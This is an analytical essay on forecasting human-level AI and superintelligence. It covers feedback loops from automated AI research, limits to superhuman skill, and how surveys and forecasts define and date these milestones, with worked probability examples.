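The estimates so far assume that people set the pace of research. I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion doesn't necessarily follow, even if AI does all the research. Better AI makes research more productive, but each discovery may make the next one harder to find. Progress speeds itself up only if the gain in productivity outweighs the added difficulty.

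They say that AI has reached self-sustaining acceleration if its progress would keep getting faster without any growth in staff or computing power. For this, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The last quantity is the 6.5 from the previous calculation, if better algorithms help as much as more computing power does. Each additional point on the index would then have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

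Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% for each point on the index. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them roughly four times as productive. Studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and the index has risen by 16 points since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), whereas 15% a point would have made staff more than nine times as productive. The true gain is probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The paper concludes that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, although they appear to be getting stronger.

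A loop below the threshold can still matter a lot. Suppose researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms. With a gain of 9% a point, the better AI eventually brings a further improvement of about 48%, then 25%, then 13%, and so on. These improvements shrink toward zero, but together they turn the initial doubling into a nearly fivefold gain.

The 15% threshold is also quite sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they estimate. But research effort has probably grown much more than threefold in the past year, which raises the threshold again. Two of the paper's nine authors wrote in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that the calibration is "very loose" and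 that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The calculation is therefore weak evidence about whether the loop has crossed the threshold, and is more useful for showing which measurements would settle the question.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

AI companies have published several signs that AI is speeding up their research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint on Anthropic's programming. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

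Lines of code are a poor measure of research, however. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of a project's time and everything else takes 60%. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the project takes 64% as long, a speedup of about 1.6 times. Even if the writing took no time, the speedup would be only about 1.7 times. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic's problem with code review is an example of it.

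Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, a more relevant measurement because it concerns judgement. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is evidence against the common objection that AI can't automate research because it lacks taste, meaning a sense of what is worth trying. But the result comes from the company that makes the model, and choosing one step well is easier than directing a research programme for a year.

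OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI that writes code had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that its researchers find AI much more valuable than they did before, since the same chips could have run experiments. But the figure does not measure results, and OpenAI did not publish the starting share, so the rise could have been from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%.

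The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic has set out. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI makes companies so productive that 100 employees could do the work of 10,000 or more, while people keep control of the direction. In the third, AI improves itself without human help. Anthropic places itself on the second path and does not claim that AI has reached the third.

### What could slow the loop

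The need to run experiments is probably the most serious obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. Thousands of AI systems doing research might think of a promising idea every minute, but they would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. Nobody knows to what extent better thinking can replace experiments, and the best attempt to estimate this from company data was inconclusive.

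The objection about diminishing returns is easier to answer. Economists have estimated that keeping chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could increase its number of AI researchers 18-fold in a little over a year if effective compute grows tenfold annually. This is a good reply where progress depends on thinking, but the company wouldn't also have 18 times as many laboratories, and new chips would still take time to manufacture.

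AI could also speed up only the easy part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Better algorithms may also be useless without more computing power, in which case a company that automated its research would still have to wait for new data centres.

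The loop also needs only the abilities useful for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in the near term in programming, mathematics and other work that computers can easily check than in AI's abilities in general. The resulting systems could be far better than any mathematician at mathematics but no better than a typical person at running a school. They would be superhuman at many tasks without being superintelligent, though some of their discoveries might help AI learn tasks like running a school too.

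There is also no particular reason to expect the loop to start at human-level AI. A typical adult can't do AI research, so a system that matched the median person at most tasks might not be able to do it. But AI is unusually good at programming and mathematics, and might automate much of AI research while it is still worse than most people at other things. The acceleration would then begin before human-level AI, and might either continue past that level or end by the time AI reached it.

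Even a strong enough feedback loop may take years. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, but the simulation gives some reason to doubt that automating research must bring superintelligence within weeks.

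A gap of only a few weeks between human-level and superhuman AI would require a much stronger feedback loop than the one Cunningham and colleagues estimate. The loop would have to improve nearly every ability, and it could not depend much on new chips or slow experiments. A gap of a few years requires far less and would be consistent with the recent pace of progress and a moderate boost from automated research. We should take the possibility of a short gap seriously, but we can't assume it and treat forecasts of human-level AI and superintelligence as interchangeable.

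### How much room there is above human skill

The gap also depends on how much better than people a program can be. Draughts left little room to improve on human play. Computer scientists proved in 2007, 13 years after Chinook became champion, that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A program can still get better at exploiting weak opponents, but it can't do better than draw against a perfect one. Chess has had more room, since engines had gained over 650 rating points on the best human by 2020. In the photograph test, the trained annotator was wrong about 5% of the time, so no program could beat that score by more than about five percentage points.

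Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI to have little room to surpass people in much of the work that matters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI could match the best humans at such work but not surpass them, however fast it runs. A system could then do every intellectual job as well as any human can without exceeding people by the clear margin that superintelligence requires.

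Forecasting does have a ceiling, because some of the future depends on chance. Suppose that an event has a 70% probability given everything anyone could know. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average, where lower is better:

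0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Suppose each question in a forecasting tournament concerns an event with a 70% chance of happening. The best possible forecast, 70%, has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, while a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22. A tournament would need over 300 such questions to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence, so a single high or low finish by an AI in a shorter contest is weak evidence about how much room for improvement remains.

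But we don't know that human forecasters are close to this ceiling. There may be a lot of room to improve on them when a forecast depends on scattered information. An event that looks 70% likely to a well-informed person might look 95% likely to a system that had read every local newspaper in the country and compared thousands of similar cases. There may be almost no room when a forecast depends on chance, as it can in chaotic systems. Genewein and colleagues give the example of weather, which even a superintelligence could not simulate precisely far ahead.

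There already seems to be considerable room for AI to surpass skilled people at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence against the view that skilled people are already near the limit. It is weaker evidence against what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because someone who gives to a charity may not be acting against their own interests. A closer test would be whether AI can talk people into ruinous investments, but researchers could hardly run it with people's real savings.

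## What forecasts ask and what they predict

Nobody can yet measure how long the gap will be, so most published dates for human-level AI and superintelligence come from asking people for their judgement. For milestones described as human-level AI or close to it, the answers range from 2028 to 2116. Some of that spread is disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Much of the rest arises because forecasters answered different questions, though some appears even when the questions are almost identical.

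### The current dates

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 round, which 2,778 people answered, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption, and ignore aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

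The latest round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives a date of 2042 for HLMI. But the researchers answered in December 2024, before any of the 2025 and 2026 models came out. The response rate was only 10%, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less at these venues.

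The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile, as they performed in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

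Metaculus, where anyone can enter and update a forecast, has two well-known questions on general AI. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test (a typed conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person), solve language puzzles, do well at school mathematics and learn an old Atari game. The "first general AI system" must pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many subjects, write programs and control a robot that assembles a model car.

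The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, starts its forecast with a programming milestone. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as existing once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

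| Who answered | When | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI, as the institute defines it, exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
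| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | As for the experts | 2047, if before 2100 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus users | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Scott Alexander (Astral Codex Ten) | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |

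Each researcher in the 2023 survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%, so the resulting dates are not medians in the ordinary sense. Averaging the years themselves would have been of little use, because a few people gave enormous numbers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, calculates that the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years.

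The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, which makes the overall chance by then about 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057. This is only approximate, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but it is a better estimate than 2050 of when the panel expects AGI.

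The panellists are also predicting one another's opinions. In the discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics objected to how an earlier report had presented a question of this kind. The institute accepted the point and now explains in the report that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would say, in 2030, that AI most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. This differs from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because the survey would produce the same figure if every expert were certain that progress would be slow but expected 23% of panellists to mistakenly call it rapid.

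### How much the bar explains

A milestone that requires everything another one does, and more, can't arrive first, so consistent forecasts should give it the later date. The two Metaculus forecasts do this, placing the harder set of tests four years after the easier one. Both dates come from the same site and month, so the difference in the tests probably accounts for most of those four years.

The expert panel's forecast is inconsistent with the surveyed researchers' forecast. HLMI, a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would seem to meet the panel's definition easily, because the definition leaves out physical jobs, lets the system fail a tenth of the tasks and allows five times the human cost. The panel's date should therefore be earlier, but it is eight years later than the researchers' latest date for HLMI, even though the panel answered 16 months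 after they did.

Differences in definition might reconcile the two forecasts. "Human workers" might mean average workers, and a machine could beat them at everything while losing to professionals at the 90th percentile. The panel's definition also requires that the system be on sale and that most panellists recognise it as AGI, which could add a few years. But it's at least as likely that the two groups disagree about the pace of progress.

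Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. In the same round, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But this is one benchmark in one field, and AI has improved fastest at programming.

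People who expect HLMI early don't have a clearly better forecasting record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's progress about equally well, and the slight advantage of those with later dates could easily be chance. We therefore can't yet use people's skill at predicting next year's benchmarks to decide whose HLMI date to believe.

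When AGI is defined less demandingly, some researchers say it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Under this definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 43.7% expected it within five years, with a median answer of three to five years away. Only 5.9% said that superintelligence exists. The sample is small and may be unrepresentative, but the same people gave very different answers when asked about the two milestones separately.

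The AI Futures Project's early date for the automated coder owes a lot to its narrow scope. In AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He expects the excess over 1 to double every five months, and the automated coder to arrive when programmers are about 20 times as fast. The time required is

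log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

which gives about May 2028. The result is sensitive to the starting point. With a present speed-up of 1.04, which he considers close to a lower bound, the same calculation takes about 44 months and gives the spring of 2030.

This calculation does not cover law, medicine or management. The project uses "AGI" for a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and forecasts superintelligence separately. Anyone who cites the coder date to report that AI Futures "predicts AGI in 2028" therefore applies the date to the wrong milestone. The dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown by governments. The project settled on that assumption only in August. Before then, its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly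 assumed none.

### Sixty-nine years from a change of wording

The researchers' forecasts for the two milestones fail the consistency check by a much wider margin than the panel's do. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation. Yet the forecast dates in the 2023 survey were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 56 in the answers from December 2024, so it can't be a fluke of one sample.

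Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, in which the form of a question changes the answer. They also point to two differences in how the questions were set up. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. That might bring the date forward a little, but it is very unlikely to do so by 69 years.

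The other difference looks more important. Before they gave a date for full automation, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a plumber working in a cramped old house may well put the automation of "all occupations" a century away, but someone asked about "every task" may not think of any particular hard case. If so, respondents would probably have given a later HLMI date had they considered the hardest cases. Thinking about one job that is hard to automate may also have made them too pessimistic about the rest.

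Forecasts of the same milestone depend on whether people are asked for years or probabilities. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and did the reverse for the other half. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. In the raw answers, according to Adamczewski, the median respondent asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% said 20 years, but the median respondent asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%.

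These effects are large compared with the gaps between many headline dates. Differences between the questions could explain all eight years between the panel's 2050 and the researchers' 2042. Changes over time are more informative when the wording stays fixed. The 2022 and 2023 surveys defined HLMI identically and gave 2060 and 2047, so opinion very probably shifted in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

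Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has been reported far more widely than the much later date for automating all occupations. Partly for that reason, he proposes pooling the answers about tasks and occupations into one result, using a median rather than an average. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates together instead of a single year, so that readers can see that the probability is spread over many years. Quoting a range is good advice. Pooling is more debatable, as he acknowledges, because if respondents took the questions to be about different events, 2073 is not a forecast for either event.

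A single date is especially misleading for full automation. Adamczewski examined the probabilities that individual respondents implied for 2080 and 2100 and found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. A 50% date in the early twenty-second century combines the answers of these two groups, and few individuals hold that view.

Specialists also confuse the wordings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year difference as a framing effect. But it describes HLMI as AI that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is the definition from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. If the 2023 survey had used that definition, a much later date for full automation would be unsurprising, because automating all jobs is much harder than matching typical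 people at most of them. The difference is puzzling only because both 2023 questions were worded with "every" or "all".

### Forecasts of the gap

Müller and Bostrom asked four groups about the gap in 2012 and 2013: participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants at a conference on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The results, on the PT-AI conference website, give the median probability that superintelligence would exist within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. AI Impacts later asked researchers how likely AI was to be "vastly better than humans" across all professions after the same intervals.

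| Who answered | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| All of Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 10% | 75% |
| AGI conference | 15% | 90% |
| Philosophy of AI conference | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| AI researchers, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The overall figure of 75% within 30 years depends heavily on who replied. Participants at the AGI conference supplied 72 of the 170 responses and were far more confident than the other three groups. Those groups gave 50% to 60%, close to what AI Impacts found in its larger surveys. People who attend a conference on AGI are likely to have unusual views about it, so 50% to 60% seems a fairer summary of what AI researchers thought.

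None of these groups expected superintelligence to follow immediately. The typical respondent thought a gap of less than two years unlikely and a gap of more than thirty years quite possible. The 2023 figures give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 60% chance that vastly superhuman AI follows within thirty years. If the date and the gap are independent, the chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2077 is at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The total is somewhat higher because HLMI could also come after 2047 and superintelligence could still follow by 2077.

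Answers to a related pair of questions suggest that researchers separate superintelligence from rapid change. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), on the 2016 survey, reports a median 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within 2 years of HLMI, and 80% within 30 years. The 2022 and 2023 surveys found the same. The median answer for dramatic progress within 30 years is therefore well above the one for vastly superhuman AI, which makes sense if large numbers of human-level machines would be enough to transform research.

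Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much shorter gap. Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) is about the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. In July 2025 the median of 320 forecasters was 29.9 months. Together they gave a 25% chance to a gap of less than about 8 months and a 25% chance to one of more than 120 months, including 12% for more than 50 years. By October 2025 the median of 332 forecasters had risen to 32.6 months. On a companion question about a superintelligent "oracle", a system that only answers questions, the median was 22.4 months.

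Metaculus forecasters give a chance of well over 25% that superintelligence will follow weak AGI within two years, compared with 10% in the researcher surveys for the gap after HLMI. The different starting points can't explain the shorter Metaculus gap, because weak AGI is much easier to reach than HLMI, so getting from there to superintelligence should take longer. More likely reasons are that the forecasters are different people, that they answered later, and perhaps that people who follow AI closely enough to forecast it on a website tend to expect fast progress. The spread from 8 months to 10 years within this single group also makes its median of about 30 months a weak basis for any plan that depends on the gap.

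The AI Futures Project models an earlier transition, from the automated coder to an AI that equals top experts at virtually everything. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, adjusts the model by capping the length of this transition at two, five or ten years, or setting no cap, with equal probability. The transition therefore takes at most about two years in at least a quarter of his simulations, and at most about ten in at least three quarters. He also sets a minimum of six months with 25% probability, to allow for delays that the model may leave out. These numbers are judgements, but they treat the length of the transition as a separate uncertainty, which a single date for "AGI" cannot do.

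### From two forecasts to one

To forecast when superintelligence will arrive, we need to combine a forecast of human-level AI with a forecast of the gap between the two. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI will arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2040, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. She also thinks that the gap will be 1, 3 or 10 years, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, whenever human-level AI arrives. This gives nine possible dates for superintelligence, and the probability of each is the probability of the arrival date multiplied by the probability of the gap.

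| Human-level AI | Gap of 1 year (0.3) | Gap of 3 years (0.4) | Gap of 10 years (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (0.5) | 2029: 0.15 | 2031: 0.20 | 2038: 0.15 |
| 2032 (0.3) | 2033: 0.09 | 2035: 0.12 | 2042: 0.09 |
| 2040 (0.2) | 2041: 0.06 | 2043: 0.08 | 2050: 0.06 |

The chance of human-level AI by 2032 is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The chance of superintelligence by then is 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, because it requires human-level AI to arrive in 2028 and superintelligence to follow within three years. By 2035 two more cells count, which raises the chance to 0.35 + 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.56. If a newspaper reported that this forecaster considers advanced AI "80% likely by 2032", readers who took that to mean superintelligence would think she gives it more than twice the probability she does.

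Adding her medians for the two steps gives too early a date for superintelligence. Her median for human-level AI, the first year by which the probability reaches 50%, is 2028, and her median gap is 3 years, which gives 2031. But she puts the chance of superintelligence by 2031 at only 0.35, and her median for it is 2035. Both of her forecasts have a long tail of late outcomes, whose length the medians don't reflect, and a delay at either step is enough to push superintelligence past 2031.

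Means do add up. Her mean date for human-level AI is 2031.6 and her mean gap is 4.5 years, so her mean date for superintelligence is 2036.1. But this is little help with real surveys, where a few answers of a million years can dominate the mean.

Adding the median gap to the median date can also be misleading with published forecasts. In October 2025, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was September 27, 2027, and the median gap between that and superintelligence was 32.6 months. These add up to June 2030, but there may be nobody on Metaculus who predicted superintelligence for that month. About 1,700 people forecast the date, while 332 forecast the gap. Even if the same people had made both forecasts, the sum would probably be too early as a median, because both forecasts have long tails.

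That last point depends on the date and the gap being independent, and they may not be. If automated research brings human-level AI early, it may also shorten the gap. In the extreme case, the shortest gaps always go with the earliest arrivals, while the forecaster's overall probabilities for each date and each gap stay the same. Arrival in 2028 then comes with a gap of 1 year (probability 0.3) or 3 years (0.2), arrival in 2032 with 3 years (0.2) or 10 years (0.1), and arrival in 2040 always with 10 years (0.2). The chance of superintelligence by 2032 rises from 0.35 to 0.5, and by 2035 from 0.56 to 0.7. Her median date for superintelligence is now 2031, so adding the median gap to the median arrival date gives the right answer in this case.

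The chance that superintelligence comes after 2042 also rises, from 0.14 to 0.2, because a late arrival of human-level AI now goes with a longer gap before superintelligence. The mean date stays at 2036.1, but the dates are more spread out, so a government would have to prepare for superintelligence both sooner and later than if the arrival date and the gap were independent.

An early arrival could also go with a long gap. Companies might reach human-level AI early by spending heavily on computing power, then take a long time to reach superintelligence because they can't keep raising that spending. In the extreme case, the chance of superintelligence by 2032 falls to 0.2. The same forecasts for the date and the gap are thus consistent with any probability from 0.2 to 0.5, so anyone who publishes both still has to state how the date and the gap are related.

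### What a comparable forecast states

Anyone who claims that a system is human-level has to state which humans, which tasks and what cost they have in mind. A forecaster has to do the same, and also state whether her date is for when the system first exists or for when it is widely used. Few current forecasts include all four.

| Milestone | Which humans | Which tasks | Cost | Existence or use |
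|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | "Human workers" | Every task | Below human cost | Feasibility |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professionals, 2025 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Up to five times human cost | On sale, and most panellists agree |
| Automated coder | An AI company's own engineers | Software engineering | Implied by the company's choice | What the company would prefer to do |
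| AGI (Astral Codex Ten) | Unstated | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Unstated | Existence, with use forecast separately |
| AGI (Playtech) | A well-trained person | "A wide range" | Unstated | Existence |

A single post by the Forecasting Research Institute gives two different standards for the same milestone. The main text compares the system with professionals at the 90th percentile, while a footnote describes the milestone as exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An expert might reasonably expect AI to reach the second standard several years after the first.

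A forecast's date can depend as much on whether it is for AI existing or being used as on how capable the AI must be. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. He gives a 25% chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from then until AI does at least half of those jobs, will last less than 3 years, and a 50% chance that it will last less than 10. For comparison, he estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. A reader who wants to know when offices will change needs the date for use, while someone worried about what a single dangerous system could do needs the date for existence.

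"A 50% chance of AGI by 2035" could mean almost any row of the table. A forecaster could instead give a 50% chance that, by the end of 2035, some company will sell a system that does 90% of the tasks in every desk job as well as the median person in that job, for no more than that person's wage. The same forecaster might choose a later date, such as 2045, for a 50% chance that employers will have handed over half of this work to such systems.

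## How public discussion mixes the expectations

Few public statements about AI carefully specify the tasks, the people used for comparison and the cost. Surveys of the public may leave "AGI" undefined, and reporters and company heads often switch between human-level AI and superintelligence without saying so.

### What the US public expects

The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, runs a repeated survey of American adults called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). In 2023 the median forecasts were 2 years for AGI, 5 years for human-level AI and 5 years for superintelligence. The survey did not define these terms, because its designers wanted a baseline of what people expect when they interpret the words themselves. A similar question about sentient AI begins "If you had to guess, how many years from now". *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis,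 Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes the data as nationally representative and counts 3,500 respondents across one wave in 2021 and two in 2023.

Putting AGI before human-level AI makes sense if "general" suggests a wide range of abilities at a modest level, which is roughly how Agüera y Arcas uses the word. The two fives are harder to interpret. Respondents may not distinguish human-level AI from superintelligence, or they may expect a gap of only a few months between the two. Or they may have answered 5 because it is a round number, when 4 and 7 would have been closer to what they thought.

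Two survey questions can have the same median answer even if nobody gave the same answer to both. Suppose three people expect human-level AI in 2, 5 and 10 years and, in the same order, superintelligence in 5, 20 and 4 years. Both medians are 5 years, but the first two people expect superintelligence 3 and 15 years after human-level AI, and the third expects it 6 years before.

The medians show that some people put superintelligence no later than human-level AI. At least half the sample must have answered 5 or less for superintelligence. If 40% answered less than 5 for human-level AI, the other 60% answered 5 or more, so at least 10% of the sample must be in both groups. Those people either expected no gap or had the order backwards. The institute has published the individual answers, so anyone could count the true share.

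Two changes to the survey would help distinguish the explanations. The institute could give definitions to a random half of the sample. If the medians were further apart in that half than in the other, people had been confusing the terms. The institute could also ask how many months would pass between human-level AI and superintelligence. People who expect a short gap would give a small number, while people who had rounded their earlier answers would give a gap of several years.

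A newer survey wave doesn't settle the matter. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) mainly compares two samples surveyed in November and December 2024: 1,099 adults in a census-matched sample and 1,510 from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. It also repeats the earlier finding that the public expects these systems within 2 to 5 years. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, so a poll of Prolific users is a doubtful substitute for a representative one.

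In the new wave's census-matched sample, 48% reported none of the listed experiences with robots or AI, only 29% had ever had a conversation with one, and 17% believed sentient ones already existed. People with so little experience of AI probably didn't have a firm view of how human-level AI differs from superintelligence. So confusion seems the most likely explanation for much of the overlap in 2023, although this inference relies on a different sample from a year later.

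AIMS also combined the two levels in a policy question. In 2023, 63% of respondents supported a ban on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is smarter than humans. Someone who objects to any AGI could say yes, and so could someone who would accept human-level AI but not superintelligence.

### How Gizmodo compared company heads with experts

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, an article from late 2025, compares forecasts that describe different levels of AI. Its argument goes roughly like this:

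1. Company heads expect AI to overtake people soon. Their forecasts range from AGI to a machine more intelligent than all humans combined.
2. "Superintelligence or AGI" is a future system that could outperform human intelligence "on all fronts".
3. Experts gave the company heads' timeline of rapid progress only a 23% chance.
4. So most experts doubt that AI will reach superintelligence by the end of the decade.

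The 23% comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave panellists three scenarios for 2030. The 23% is for the "rapid progress" scenario, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The scenario's description uses neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". The slow scenario got 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so panellists who favoured it were not predicting that progress would stop.

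The rapid scenario describes AI that is far more capable than a typical person. A panellist could be certain that AI will match the median human at most cognitive tasks by 2029 and still favour the moderate scenario, because she doubts that AI will be curing cancer by itself. The 23% is therefore very little evidence for or against Sam Altman's forecast, quoted by Gizmodo, that AGI will probably arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

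The comparison works much better for superintelligence. As the institute later clarified, panellists were predicting what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. Suppose that, if superintelligence existed by then, 90% of the panel would choose it. An expert who expects a 23% share can then give superintelligence a probability of at most

0.23 / 0.9 ≈ 26%.

Any higher probability would push the expected share above 23%, even if nobody chose the rapid scenario in any other future. At least one forecaster has said that he misread the question as asking for the probability of rapid progress. Under that reading, the limit is about 23%, because a world with superintelligence would surely resemble the rapid scenario more than the others. The forecasts therefore support Gizmodo's headline, which is about superintelligence, but not the suggestion that the experts also reject Altman's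 forecast.

The dates differ too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, while the panel was asked about 2030. An expert who thinks rapid progress is unlikely by 2030 must think it at least as unlikely by 2027, so the 23% figure understates how far the panel's view of timing is from Amodei's.

But some of that disagreement may be about how fast AI will change the world rather than what it will be able to do. One expert quoted by Gizmodo wrote that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years" and expected unforeseen barriers even if AI advanced surprisingly fast. Someone with this view could accept Amodei's forecast and still reject a scenario that includes new cures for cancer.

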